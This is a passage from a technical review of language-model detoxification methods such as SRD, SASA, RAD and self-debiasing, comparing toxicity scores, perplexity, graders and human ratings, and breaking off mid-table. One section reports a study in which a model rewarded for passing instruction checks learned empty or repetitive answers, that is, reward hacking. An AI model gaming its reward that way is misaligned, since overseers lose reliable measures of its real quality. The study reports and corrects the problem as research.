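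Alignment training didn't guarantee accurate toxicity judgments. Llama-2-7b-chat, an older chat model, flagged 46.4% of the harmless texts, and its AUC of 0.764 was barely above that of base Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B was the only base model tested, so the evidence that tuning helps comes from a single pair of models.

The model was worse at judging text written by people. On 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate, a dataset annotated for hate without explicit abuse, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.929 on ToxiGen's machine-written sentences. SRD training raised the AUC on the tweets only to 0.709, although accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%.

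Earlier work had concluded that language models couldn't judge toxicity themselves. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find the toxic segments in a prompt, given a few examples. GPT2-XL found 3.8% of them, LLaMA2-7B 12.5% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 13.1%. The models also failed to clean up toxic text when asked. Mistral's rewrites scored 0.49 for toxicity, compared with 0.18 for the reference procedure, which used the Perspective API to find the segments.

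The jump from 13% to almost perfect detection overstates the progress between the two studies. Marking the exact segments that Perspective flags as toxic is harder than classifying a whole sentence, and Perspective scored 100% in CMD's test by definition. The models were also different. Still, the results explain why CMD, which Tang and colleagues call a self-detoxification framework, uses outside help to prepare its training data. A separate network finds the toxic segments, another model replaces them with harmless text, and Perspective selects the least toxic continuation. After training on this data, LLaMA2-7B needed no outside module at generation time, and the share of prompts that produced toxic text fell from 29.8% to 4.3%.

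Zhang and colleagues compared the two sources of data by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs made from the same 6,000 prompts. On ToxiGen, the share of toxic outputs fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD's data and to 11.4% with SRD's. Dropping the external detector did not make the training less effective for this model and this kind of text.

### Results after training

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and evaluated on another 4,000. They scored the outputs with Perspective, and the toxic share is the percentage of outputs scoring above 0.5. This is a different measure from the toxic rate over 25 continuations. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each cell shows the value before and after SRD.

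| Model | Toxic share | Highest score | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% → 20.0% | 96.8% → 90.6% | 1.85 → 4.44 | 47.5% → 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% → 21.5% | 95.6% → 92.0% | 2.77 → 3.26 | 46.0% → 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% → 8.0% | 94.4% → 90.2% | 5.38 → 4.84 | 35.3% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% → 13.7% | 96.8% → 90.4% | 2.11 → 4.82 | 60.5% → 63.2% |

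SRD halved the toxic share for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one output in five was still toxic. The worst outputs improved much less. The highest toxicity score fell by six points, and the average of the 50 highest fell from 90.0% to 78.5%. DPO makes toxic text less probable but doesn't rule it out, and nothing checks the output after training.

The rewrites were much less toxic than the trained model's own output. Perspective rated only 0.01% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rewrites as toxic. The model can evidently produce text that Perspective rates as non-toxic when a program interrupts it and prompts it for a correction, but training carried only part of this ability over to ordinary generation. A developer might get less toxic text by running the checks during use, but this would require the extra computation that training was meant to avoid.

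Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct judged toxicity less accurately than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its toxic share fell more, by 76% compared with 49%. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, five times as high for the smaller model.

The comparison with other training data has the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a toxic share of 27.8% with ParaDetox, a set of human-written rewrites, and 25.3% with DetoxLLM, whose data come from ChatGPT, compared with 20.0% with SRD. But training with SRD used more pairs and went through them twice, and training with ParaDetox used a learning rate one-tenth as high. Some of SRD's advantage may come from more training rather than better pairs.

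The fluency results are also hard to interpret. Perplexity more than doubled for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fell for the 3B model. The 8B model's original perplexity of 1.85 is extremely low, which usually means that the text is very predictable, and one published example of its toxic output repeats nearly the same insult several times. The increase may partly reflect less repetition, but human ratings would be needed to confirm this.

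The models kept their general abilities after training. MMLU accuracy didn't fall for any of the four. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 86% to 85% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 85% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training each model on text it wrote itself, which introduces no outside knowledge that could conflict with the model's own.

SRD training on ToxiGen prompts was less effective on another kind of prompt. It reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share of toxic outputs by 76% on ToxiGen but by only 20% on ParaDetox, from 9.16% to 7.30%. Building the pairs from ParaDetox prompts instead lowered the ParaDetox share to 6.38%. A developer should therefore build the pairs from prompts like those the product will receive. This takes time. Processing 3,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 6.5 hours, so 20,000 prompts would take about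 43 hours at that rate.

### Self-critique as a reward

A model's judgments can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 2 to write text and a frozen copy of the model to criticise it. The critic receives a definition of toxicity and three examples, then marks parts of the output as toxic or harmless. The words in those parts receive their own reward, so the model learns which words caused a bad score. Wu and colleagues had the same aim and queried Perspective after every sentence.

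On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Llama 2's average maximum toxicity was 0.276 after training with Perspective's rewards alone and 0.176 with the critic's rewards added. The toxic rate fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. In a separate check, giving the extra rewards to random words brought no improvement, so the gain depends on which words the critic chooses.

Perspective supplied the main reward, and the critic's reward counted half as much. Cao and colleagues also report that the critic's rewards alone worked better than Perspective's alone. That would be a stronger argument for dropping the separate scorer, but their experiments also included GPT-2 Large with GPT-3.5 as the critic, and the critic's prompt could contain the Perspective score. The result doesn't establish that Llama 2 could have reduced its toxicity using only its own judgments.

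### Why likelihood alone is a poor reward

The cheapest self-guided reward would be the likelihood of the text under the original model, with no verdicts or contrasting prompts. The shared formula shows what this would do. In the form used for RAD and SASA, where β multiplies the reward, setting the reward to log p₀ gives

p(y) = p₀(y)^(1+β) / Z

The reward makes whatever the model already tends to write more likely, including abuse after an abusive prompt. If "stupid" has a probability of 0.6 after "You are" and "late" has 0.4, then with β = 1 the probability of "stupid" rises to 0.69 and that of "late" falls to 0.31.

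A further problem with longer answers is that repetition raises their average log-likelihood per word without improving them. Developers usually use this average to avoid penalising length. Suppose the words of a sentence have a typical probability of 0.2. If the model repeats the sentence nine times, each repeated word may have a probability of 0.95, because the earlier text makes it easy to predict. The typical probability over the whole answer is then about 0.81.

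Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) observed this inflation in training in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They worked on instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. When they rewarded Qwen3-1.7B only for passing the checks, its answers became short and empty, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of their quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 10. To restore quality, they added a bonus for answers that were likely given the request alone.

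Quality fell to 1.91 instead. The average answer grew from 485 tokens before training to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. The likelihood bonus added at most 0.1 to a reward of up to 1, and the rise in likelihood increased it by only about 0.03, but the model still learned to repeat itself. Most of the loss in quality had already occurred without the bonus, so adding it mainly changed the way the model failed.

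Keeping the likelihood within a range worked better. Yoon and colleagues measured the likelihood of the original model's answers with and without the extra demands, and gave a fixed bonus only when an answer's likelihood fell between these two values. Answers above the upper value received no reward at all. With this rule, quality was 4.01, and the model still passed more checks than before training.

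A model's explicit judgment can be a usable reward even when its raw likelihood is not. Another variant gave the bonus when the original model judged the answer good. On Tülu 3 8B, this produced a quality score of 4.64, compared with 5.23 for the likelihood range and 5.43 with a larger model as judge. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 5.23, which was better than the range's 4.95 and almost matched the larger judge's 5.32.

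None of this work tested toxicity. DLMA provides more direct evidence on safety, because its score comes from likelihoods and its aim is harmless answers. Two features should keep repetition from inflating that score. A repeated sentence is highly predictable under both of DLMA's prompts, so most of the gain cancels in the ratio. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning keeps generating new text and can learn that repetition raises its reward. When Liu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 preferred the DPO version in 42% of comparisons and the other in 15%, but they did not report whether repetition was the cause. DLMA's perplexity fell slightly, from 2.41 to 2.23, but this doesn't rule out repetition, because repetitive text also has low perplexity. Developers using any likelihood-based reward should therefore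 track answer length and repeated phrases alongside toxicity and perplexity.

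## Checking that toxicity fell

In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood reward rose while the answers got worse, and the researchers could see the decline only because a different model rated the answers' quality. Detoxification carries the same risk. SASA favors words with higher margins, so its output will tend to have higher margins than unsteered text even if the boundary mostly tracks swearing and fails to detect threats. Only an independent grader can show whether the steering reduced abuse or just improved the model's own score.

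### The standard test

Most papers follow Gehman and colleagues in using Perspective to score 25 continuations per prompt, each at most 20 tokens long. Later papers often reuse the 10,000 ordinary prompts that Liu and colleagues sampled for DExperts. Ko and colleagues used these prompts and the challenging subset.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens can be too few to judge a text. The cut-off can also split a harmless word and leave a fragment that a classifier mistakes for an obscenity, such as the first three letters of "assembly". When they used longer samples and dropped the unfinished last sentence, Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human ratings. However, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, so abuse near the end of a long chat answer doesn't affect the score. According to Hartmann and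 colleagues, Perspective's documentation omits this limit.

The two usual metrics describe the worst of 25 continuations, while most users see only one. Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and the last scores 0.80. The maximum is 0.80, but the average is 0.08, and a user who receives one of the 25 at random has a 4% chance of getting the toxic one. The toxic rate can also understate an improvement when toxic text is common. If steering cuts the chance that a continuation is toxic from 10% to 5%, the toxic rate falls only from 93% to 72%.

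For the same reason, the toxic rate is a poor measure of how much toxic text a model writes. On the challenging prompts, SASA lowered Llama-2-7b's toxic rate from 0.974 to 0.447. If each affected prompt produced exactly one toxic continuation, 1.8% of SASA's texts would be toxic. If all 25 continuations were toxic, the share would be 44.7%. The same calculation for the unsteered model gives a range of 3.9% to 97.4%, which overlaps with SASA's. A third metric, the toxic fraction, avoids this problem because it is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5. Researchers can calculate it from scores they already have.

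### Circularity in SASA's evaluation

SASA learned its boundary from comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw, and Jigsaw's Perspective API then graded SASA's output. The API was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so it may not have been trained on the same comments. But Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity labels in this field usually derive from Perspective's annotation scheme. Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but under that scheme annotators could apply the label if either condition held.

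Toxicity scores can fall without any drop in abuse if SASA and Perspective share an error. For example, an early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the identity term. If SASA's boundary contains the same association, SASA will avoid the word "gay" and Perspective may report lower toxicity, even though the output contains no less abuse and mentions gay people less often. Welbl and colleagues found that other detoxification methods made a model worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Ko and colleagues tested SASA for gender bias, but they measured it with Perspective, so the test would not have revealed an error common to both.

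Deng and Raffel's RAD has the same weakness, so the circularity casts more doubt on the claim that SASA reduced average maximum toxicity to 0.426 than on the claim that it outperformed RAD. The comparison with RAD may still be uneven, because SASA reduced the labels to toxic or non-toxic while RAD kept the degrees of toxicity, and one of them may match Perspective's errors more closely. Comparisons with self-debiasing are less even, because that method wasn't trained on Jigsaw's comments.

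A second grader doesn't automatically help, because it may have been trained on the same data as the method it grades. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, which include the comments used for SASA and RAD. So when Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their outputs with Detoxify, they used a different network but much the same notion of toxicity. This may partly explain why, on GPT-2 Large, RAD came close to TIDE under Detoxify but clearly trailed it under Perspective.

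### Human ratings of self-debiasing

Ko and colleagues report Perspective scores and selected examples for SASA, but no human ratings. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* reports a fuller check that includes human ratings. Schick and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from the challenging subset and, for each, collected one continuation from ordinary GPT2-XL and one from the same model with strong self-debiasing. Three crowdworkers judged each continuation on the six Perspective attributes, fluency, and whether it fitted the topic. The table shows the percentage of continuations that had each property, with and without self-debiasing.

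| Property | Human raters | Perspective API | Fleiss' kappa | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 39.0 → 19.7 | 69.0 → 31.0 | 0.47 | 78.0% |
| Severe toxicity | 26.0 → 12.7 | 53.0 → 23.0 | 0.34 | 79.3% |
| Sexually explicit | 22.3 → 10.7 | 44.0 → 19.0 | 0.50 | 86.3% |
| Threat | 7.0 → 3.7 | 16.0 → 9.0 | 0.44 | 94.3% |
| Profanity | 37.3 → 20.3 | 55.0 → 26.0 | 0.60 | 83.7% |
| Identity attack | 19.3 → 9.0 | 26.0 → 10.0 | 0.34 | 84.0% |
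| Average of the six | 25.2 → 12.7 | 43.8 → 19.7 | 0.45 | 84.3% |
| Fluency | 83.3 → 87.0 | – | 0.34 | 83.3% |
| Coherence | 86.3 → 91.0 | – | 0.34 | 86.7% |

Perspective found far more toxicity than the raters did, but the relative drop was similar, at 55% according to Perspective and about half according to the raters. In one of its false alarms, Perspective gave a 76% threat score to a steered continuation in which someone says he is not a big shot.

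With only 100 continuations of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, the 19-point fall in human-rated toxicity has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The gains in fluency and coherence are 4 to 5 points, with margins of 9 to 10, so they could easily be due to chance. The ratings still make a large loss of fluency unlikely.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters agreed 94.3% of the time about threats, but kappa was only 0.44, because most continuations contain no threat and raters who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree by chance. The raters also worked from Perspective's descriptions of the attributes, so the study tests whether people who apply those descriptions see an improvement. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers judge by their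 own perceptions and that the study did not involve communities with relevant knowledge of the abuse.

Human ratings matter more as toxicity gets rarer. Welbl and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and had at least three people rate each sampled text. On average, the methods with lower Perspective scores also had lower human toxicity ratings. But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the high scores Perspective still gave.

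The way Jigsaw set the scale helps explain this. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless. On that set, a score of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance that a text is toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of a detoxified model's texts are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.18, a 16% chance. So when a method works well, most of the remaining high scores can be false alarms, and lowering them further would not help anyone. This calculation assumes that the classifier works as well on generated text as on comments, which is doubtful because it was built for online discussions.

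Raters can also notice damage that a toxicity score doesn't measure. *Whispering Experts (2024)* tested AURA, a method that intervenes on a model's neurons, on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. Five people compared each pair of continuations, one generated with AURA and one without. Coherence fell more often in the pairs where AURA had reduced toxicity.

### Scores from different years

When Jigsaw retrains Perspective, a new method can look better than an old one even though neither has changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by rescoring, in February 2023, the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

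Many of the changes were corrections. The prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023, while several prompts with unusual compound swear words went from low scores to high ones. But even when the new scores are more accurate, they can't be compared with the old ones. UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months before the study, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.332 in its paper and 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts.

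No single correction factor would fix this, because different models' scores changed by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the existing outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark for language models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd.

The SASA paper contains comparisons of this kind. Ko and colleagues copied most of their baselines for ordinary prompts from Deng and Raffel's paper, and they warn that the API versions may differ. In their table, GPT-2 Large has an average maximum toxicity of 0.327 without steering and 0.376 with PPLM, an older method that steers with a toxicity classifier. The higher number is probably due to a different set-up rather than to PPLM making the model more toxic. The unsteered model's perplexity is 6.62 in this table but was about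 25 in the DExperts test, so the API version is unlikely to be the only difference. The comparison with RAD is more reliable because Ko and colleagues ran RAD themselves.

### Graders after Perspective

As of October 2026, people who already have access to Perspective can still use it, but Jigsaw will close it at the end of the year. After that, nobody will be able to repeat SASA's evaluation with the original grader. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can use these scores to compare a new grader with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score a model's new output.

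Each replacement has drawbacks. Detoxify is open, so a developer can keep one version indefinitely, but according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and uses 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that classify text according to a written policy. A company can use them to apply its own definition of unacceptable language, but results are comparable only if everyone uses the same policy text.

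Researchers also use general chat models as graders, as Dong and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing the settings and instructions used for any such grader. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

### A test protocol

A developer comparing SASA, self-debiasing or a self-trained model with a separate scorer could proceed as follows.

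1. Generate fresh baselines. Run the unsteered model and every competing method on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, then score all the texts together with one version of the grader. Include prompts from the product as well as the challenging subset, and let the model finish its sentences. Report the toxic fraction beside the worst-case metrics. Save the texts and the scoring date, so that others can rescore them. Pozzobon and colleagues also suggest keeping a fixed control set and rescoring it before each new comparison. If its scores change, the older results need rescoring too.

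2. Add a second grader that learned from different labels. For SASA and RAD, this rules out Detoxify as the only check. The developer should also keep the final grader out of tuning. Choosing the steering strength by a grader's scores gives that grader a part in the steering, even if it never runs during generation. If the two graders rank the methods differently, people should read the texts on which they disagree.

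3. Collect human ratings without telling the raters which method wrote which text. At least three people should judge each one for toxicity, fluency and coherence. Random samples have to be large when toxicity is rare. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 1,100 texts per method at the usual significance level. Welbl and colleagues reduced this burden by showing raters more of the high-scoring texts and then weighting the results to match the original mix. Some of the sample should still come from low-scoring texts, because that is where any abuse the grader missed will be.

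4. Plot full trade-off curves, with toxicity against fluency at several steering strengths, and compare methods at the same fluency. A single setting can give the wrong impression. On ordinary prompts with GPT-2 Large, Ko and colleagues report a lowest average maximum toxicity of 0.083 for SASA and 0.114 for RAD. At a perplexity of about 10, however, RAD had already reached 0.114 while SASA was at 0.191.

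## What detoxification costs in fluency, time and memory

Developers usually have a toxicity target and want to know how much fluency they will lose by meeting it. The fairest way to compare two methods is therefore to use settings that give about the same toxicity and see which method has the lower perplexity. The same value of β can steer more strongly in one method than in another. On ordinary prompts with Llama-2-7b, β = 100 gives an average maximum toxicity of 0.217 with RAD and 0.146 with SASA.

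### Perplexity at equal toxicity

Ko and colleagues ran RAD and SASA with β from 10 to 500. On GPT-2 Large with challenging prompts, they also ran self-debiasing and toxification reversal. The table pairs settings with similar toxicity or, in the last two rows, similar perplexity. Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

| Generator and prompts | No steering | RAD | SASA | Self-debiasing |
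|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, ordinary | 0.327 at 6.62 | 0.184 at 7.54 | 0.191 at 10.16 | – |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.883 at 6.88 | 0.438 at 9.32 | 0.433 at 13.64 | – |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging, stronger steering | 0.883 at 6.88 | – | 0.267 at 15.40 | 0.263 at 23.55 |
| Llama-2-7b, ordinary | 0.323 at 5.14 | 0.143 at 6.41 | 0.146 at 7.34 | – |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.870 at 5.28 | 0.481 at 7.33 | 0.426 at 7.20 | – |
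| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.727 | 0.408 at 7.40 | 0.283 at 7.39 | – |

RAD clearly harms fluency less than SASA on GPT-2 Large. Halving toxicity on the challenging prompts raises perplexity by 35% with RAD and by 98% with SASA. RAD also harms fluency less on Llama-2-7b with ordinary prompts, where perplexity rises by 25% with RAD and by 43% with SASA.

On Llama-2-7b with challenging prompts, the method with the lower perplexity depends on the target toxicity. At a toxicity of 0.55, RAD has a perplexity of 6.86 and SASA about 6.97, interpolated between its neighbouring settings. At 0.481, RAD's perplexity rises to 7.33 and SASA's only to about 7.11. SASA can reduce toxicity further, to 0.426, with hardly any additional increase in perplexity. Its advantage is larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and larger still on AttaQ, where its lowest toxicity was about half of RAD's, at a perplexity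 of 6.3 compared with 10.5.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA doesn't always have the better trade-off. Dong and colleagues, who developed the layer-contrast method DSCD, argue that steering by external constraints reduces fluency. But on GPT-2 Large, the method with the external scorer lost less fluency.

SASA's advantage over self-debiasing also depends on the target toxicity. Ko and colleagues say that SASA wins by a large margin, which is true at strong settings. At a toxicity of 0.286, self-debiasing has a perplexity of 21.56 and SASA about 15.3. At its mildest setting, λ = 10, self-debiasing reached a toxicity of 0.380 with a perplexity of 14.27. SASA's perplexity at that toxicity is about 14.2 by interpolation, so the two are level, although SASA learned from two million labelled comments and self-debiasing used none. RAD reached a similar toxicity, 0.383, with a perplexity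 of only 10.26.

This tie needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Schick and colleagues found that λ = 10 removed only about a quarter of the unwanted text from GPT2-XL, a much weaker effect than the drop from 0.883 to 0.380 here.

Toxification reversal did worst here, although it had done much better in its developers' tests. It scored 0.773 at a perplexity of 45.78, while RAD scored 0.681 at 7.32.

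### Stronger models and harder prompts

SASA compares better with RAD when the generator is stronger and when the prompts are harder. The effect of generator strength would be expected if SASA's signal is only as good as the generator's representations. Ko and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation and note that SASA trails RAD by more on GPT-2 than on Llama-2-7b. RAD's scorer stays the same size whichever generator it steers.

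SASA's rule may explain why it loses so much fluency on easy prompts. Suppose only two candidates remain, both harmless, with margins that differ by 0.1, which gives them shares of 0.525 and 0.475. With β = 500, the difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds between them by exp(25), or about 70 billion, so SASA will choose the word with the slightly higher margin even if the generator strongly prefers the other. RAD might give the same two words rewards of 0.98 and 0.97, which multiplies the odds by only 148. How often this happens depends on the typical size of the margins, which Ko and colleagues don't report. On ordinary prompts most choices are between harmless words, so SASA could be changing a lot of text for no benefit.

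Three generators are too few to establish either trend. They differ in size, age and training data, and only one has had instruction tuning. SASA's better results on Llama could also arise partly because RAD's GPT-2 Small scorer splits text into different tokens than the Llama models do, which puts RAD at a disadvantage.

A fairer test would give RAD a scorer from the Llama family. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, built one by training the small model TinyLlama to steer Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they compared versions of RAD with each other and did not test SASA.

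The range of β tested also limits the comparison. Between β = 300 and β = 500, with Llama-2-7b on the challenging prompts, SASA's toxicity fell only from 0.442 to 0.426, so it had nearly reached its floor. RAD's was still falling, from 0.550 to 0.481. A larger β might take RAD below 0.426, probably at a higher perplexity, so which method has the lowest toxicity in these tests depends partly on where the sweep ended.

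Toxicity under SASA levels off because, once the candidate with the best margin is chosen almost every time, raising β can't change the choice. The remaining toxicity must come from steps where every candidate is bad or the classifier is wrong. Considering more candidates could help when all the current ones are bad, but it would probably make the text somewhat less fluent.

Small differences may also be noise. On the challenging prompts, RAD's perplexity with GPT-2 Large was 7.69 at β = 10 and 7.32 at β = 50, although stronger steering should not make text more predictable to the judge. Ko and colleagues report one figure per setting, without a range. For its GPT-2 XL tests, *UniDetox* reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs with different random seeds. Reporting results this way would show whether a gap like the one between 7.20 and 7.33 is more than noise.

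### Choosing a steering strength

Troshin and colleagues describe how to read a trade-off curve between toxicity and fluency, where each point is one steering strength (β). The developer picks a target toxicity and reads off the corresponding fluency. On ordinary prompts with Llama-2-7b, a target of 0.15 requires a β just under 100 with SASA and between 300 and 500 with RAD.

For the same generator and prompts, the next table shows how much each further step raises perplexity per 0.01 reduction in average maximum toxicity.

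| Change in β | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 100 to 300 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 300 to 500 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

RAD loses little fluency in its first reductions of toxicity and much more in later ones, while most of SASA's fluency loss comes at the start. RAD is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a modest reduction. A very mild SASA setting makes little sense on these numbers, because most of the fluency loss has already occurred and a stronger setting would reduce toxicity further with little additional loss. If even the strongest setting misses the target, the developer needs another measure, such as a word filter, which lowers toxicity further but more than doubles SASA's perplexity.

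The prompts used to choose the steering setting should resemble the product's traffic. Without steering, Llama-2-7b produced no toxic continuation for 81% of the ordinary prompts in 25 attempts at each, yet steering changes the word probabilities for all of them. A setting chosen on challenging prompts can therefore worsen the output for every user to fix a problem that few of them would have met.

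SASA's strength setting, β, has to be chosen again for each model. At β = 100 on the challenging prompts, its average maximum toxicity was 0.528 on Llama-2-7b and 0.283 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the preprint, Ko and colleagues also report 0.243 at β = 300 and 0.234 at β = 500 for the newer model, so most of the reduction had already happened by β = 100. *UniDetox* likewise found that the results of DExperts and two other methods varied across models. It avoids the problem by producing a detoxifying text once, with GPT-2 XL, and using the same text and settings for every other model.

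Once the developer has chosen a strength, testing it on fresh prompts is worthwhile, because the setting that scores best out of many on one set of prompts will usually do slightly worse on new ones.

### Where perplexity misleads

All of these comparisons rely on perplexity, which depends on the test setup as well as the text. GPT-2 Large without steering has a perplexity of 6.62 in Ko and colleagues' test on ordinary prompts, 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's test, and about 25 in the DExperts test, all measured with GPT-2 XL. The studies differ in how they sampled words, among other things, and excluding unlikely words during sampling lowers perplexity even without steering.

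The number of candidates has a similar effect. Three published settings for RAD on GPT-2 Large reach almost the same average maximum toxicity but have very different perplexities.

| Test | Candidates at each step | β | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Nucleus sampling, total probability 0.9 | 500 | 0.114 | 10.05 |
| Deng and Raffel | 20 | 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 |
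| Deng and Raffel | 50 | 200 | 0.112 | 23.63 |

Results vary more within one method than between RAD and SASA on the same prompts. A developer who copies RAD's β from one paper and its candidate rule from another could get a much worse result than either paper reports.

Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Ko and colleagues used different models to score GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7b, so SASA's perplexities of 15.40 on GPT-2 Large and 7.20 on Llama-2-7b don't show that it damaged Llama's text half as much. Troshin and colleagues scored Llama-2's output with OLMo-1B, a small model from a different family. A scoring model from the generator's own family may give the same text a lower perplexity.

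Repetitive text also tends to have low perplexity, and some of the steered text is repetitive. In one of Ko and colleagues' published samples, RAD responds to a prompt about family and careers by restating it almost word for word. In another, SASA writes "It's not even funny anymore. It's not even cute anymore". Both samples would probably have low perplexity.

A justified change of subject makes text less predictable. Tang and colleagues note that language models are designed to match their context, while detoxification may require departing from it. One of the challenging prompts quotes a man who insults a woman and tells her that she has "no idea". Unsteered Llama-2-7b continues with more abuse. When steered by SASA, it describes what it's like to live with an eating disorder. That continuation is grammatical and harmless, but a judge model would assign it a lower probability.

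A single change of subject can noticeably raise perplexity. Suppose a judge model gives every word of an abusive 20-word continuation a probability of 0.2, so that its perplexity is 5. A polite continuation has the same probabilities except for its first word, which changes the subject and gets 0.001. Its perplexity is 6.5. The word that improved the text therefore adds 1.5 to the perplexity, which is as large as many of the differences between the methods.

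Papers usually report the mean perplexity over all continuations, which can also hide the kind of damage done to the text. A mean of about 46, close to the reversal's, could come from text that is slightly odd throughout, or from 19 continuations at 7 and one string of nonsense at 800. The median would distinguish the two cases.

### Diversity and ordinary tasks

Diversity measures detect some problems that perplexity misses. Deng and Raffel count the distinct two-word and three-word sequences in the output and divide by its length. SASA's two sentences about what isn't funny or cute contain ten words and seven distinct two-word sequences, so their two-word score is 0.7. Ten words with no repetition would score 0.9.

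RAD barely reduces the diversity of the output until the steering is strong. With LLaMA 7B, the two-word diversity score was 0.81 without steering and 0.80 at β = 200, while toxicity fell from 0.338 to 0.185. At β = 500, toxicity was 0.125, but diversity had dropped to 0.69 and perplexity had more than doubled, from 12.93 to 29.97. The larger LLaMA models followed the same pattern. On this evidence, β = 200 is close to the strongest sensible setting for RAD with 20 candidates. Ko and colleagues report no diversity scores for SASA, so repetition may partly explain why its perplexity stays flat at high β.

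Low diversity can also improve toxicity scores without reducing the amount of toxic text. The two usual metrics take the worst of 25 continuations, and 25 varied continuations are more likely to include a toxic one than 25 similar ones. If each continuation has an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the toxic rate (the chance that at least one is toxic) is 72%. If strong steering makes all 25 identical, with the same 5% chance of being toxic, the toxic rate falls to 5%. Users see the same amount of toxic text on average in both cases, so the toxic fraction, which counts all continuations, would not change. Both RAD and SASA concentrate probability on fewer words as β rises, so some of their measured improvement could come from this effect.

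Prompts alone can reduce diversity too. *UniDetox* tested a safety instruction placed before the text. The instruction had a limited effect on the toxicity of OPT-6.7B, failed to detoxify Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and made the output much less diverse.

Troshin and colleagues also use MAUVE, which compares a collection of steered texts with a collection of unsteered ones. It can detect a general change in style even when each text remains fluent. But it penalizes every departure from the original model, including the removal of abuse, so it is more informative on ordinary prompts than on challenging ones.

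None of these measures shows whether a chat model still follows ordinary instructions. A model could keep its exam scores and still start refusing reasonable requests. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), which edits a model's parameters to make it refuse harmful requests, reports that earlier methods suffer from "over-editing", meaning that their edits also affect the model's general abilities. The paper argues that tests should include ordinary instructions because they are the inputs most similar to those the edit targets.

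Researchers have mostly applied such tests to methods that change the model, as Zhang and colleagues did after self-training. The SASA and RAD papers report no comparable tests, perhaps because neither method changes the parameters. Both methods still change the output, however, and at a high β a tiny difference in margin could replace the right digit in a calculation with a wrong one. Developers should therefore test the product's normal tasks with steering on.

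### Run time and memory

Ko and colleagues measured time and memory on Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

| Generator | Method | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No steering | 2.1 | 3.1 |
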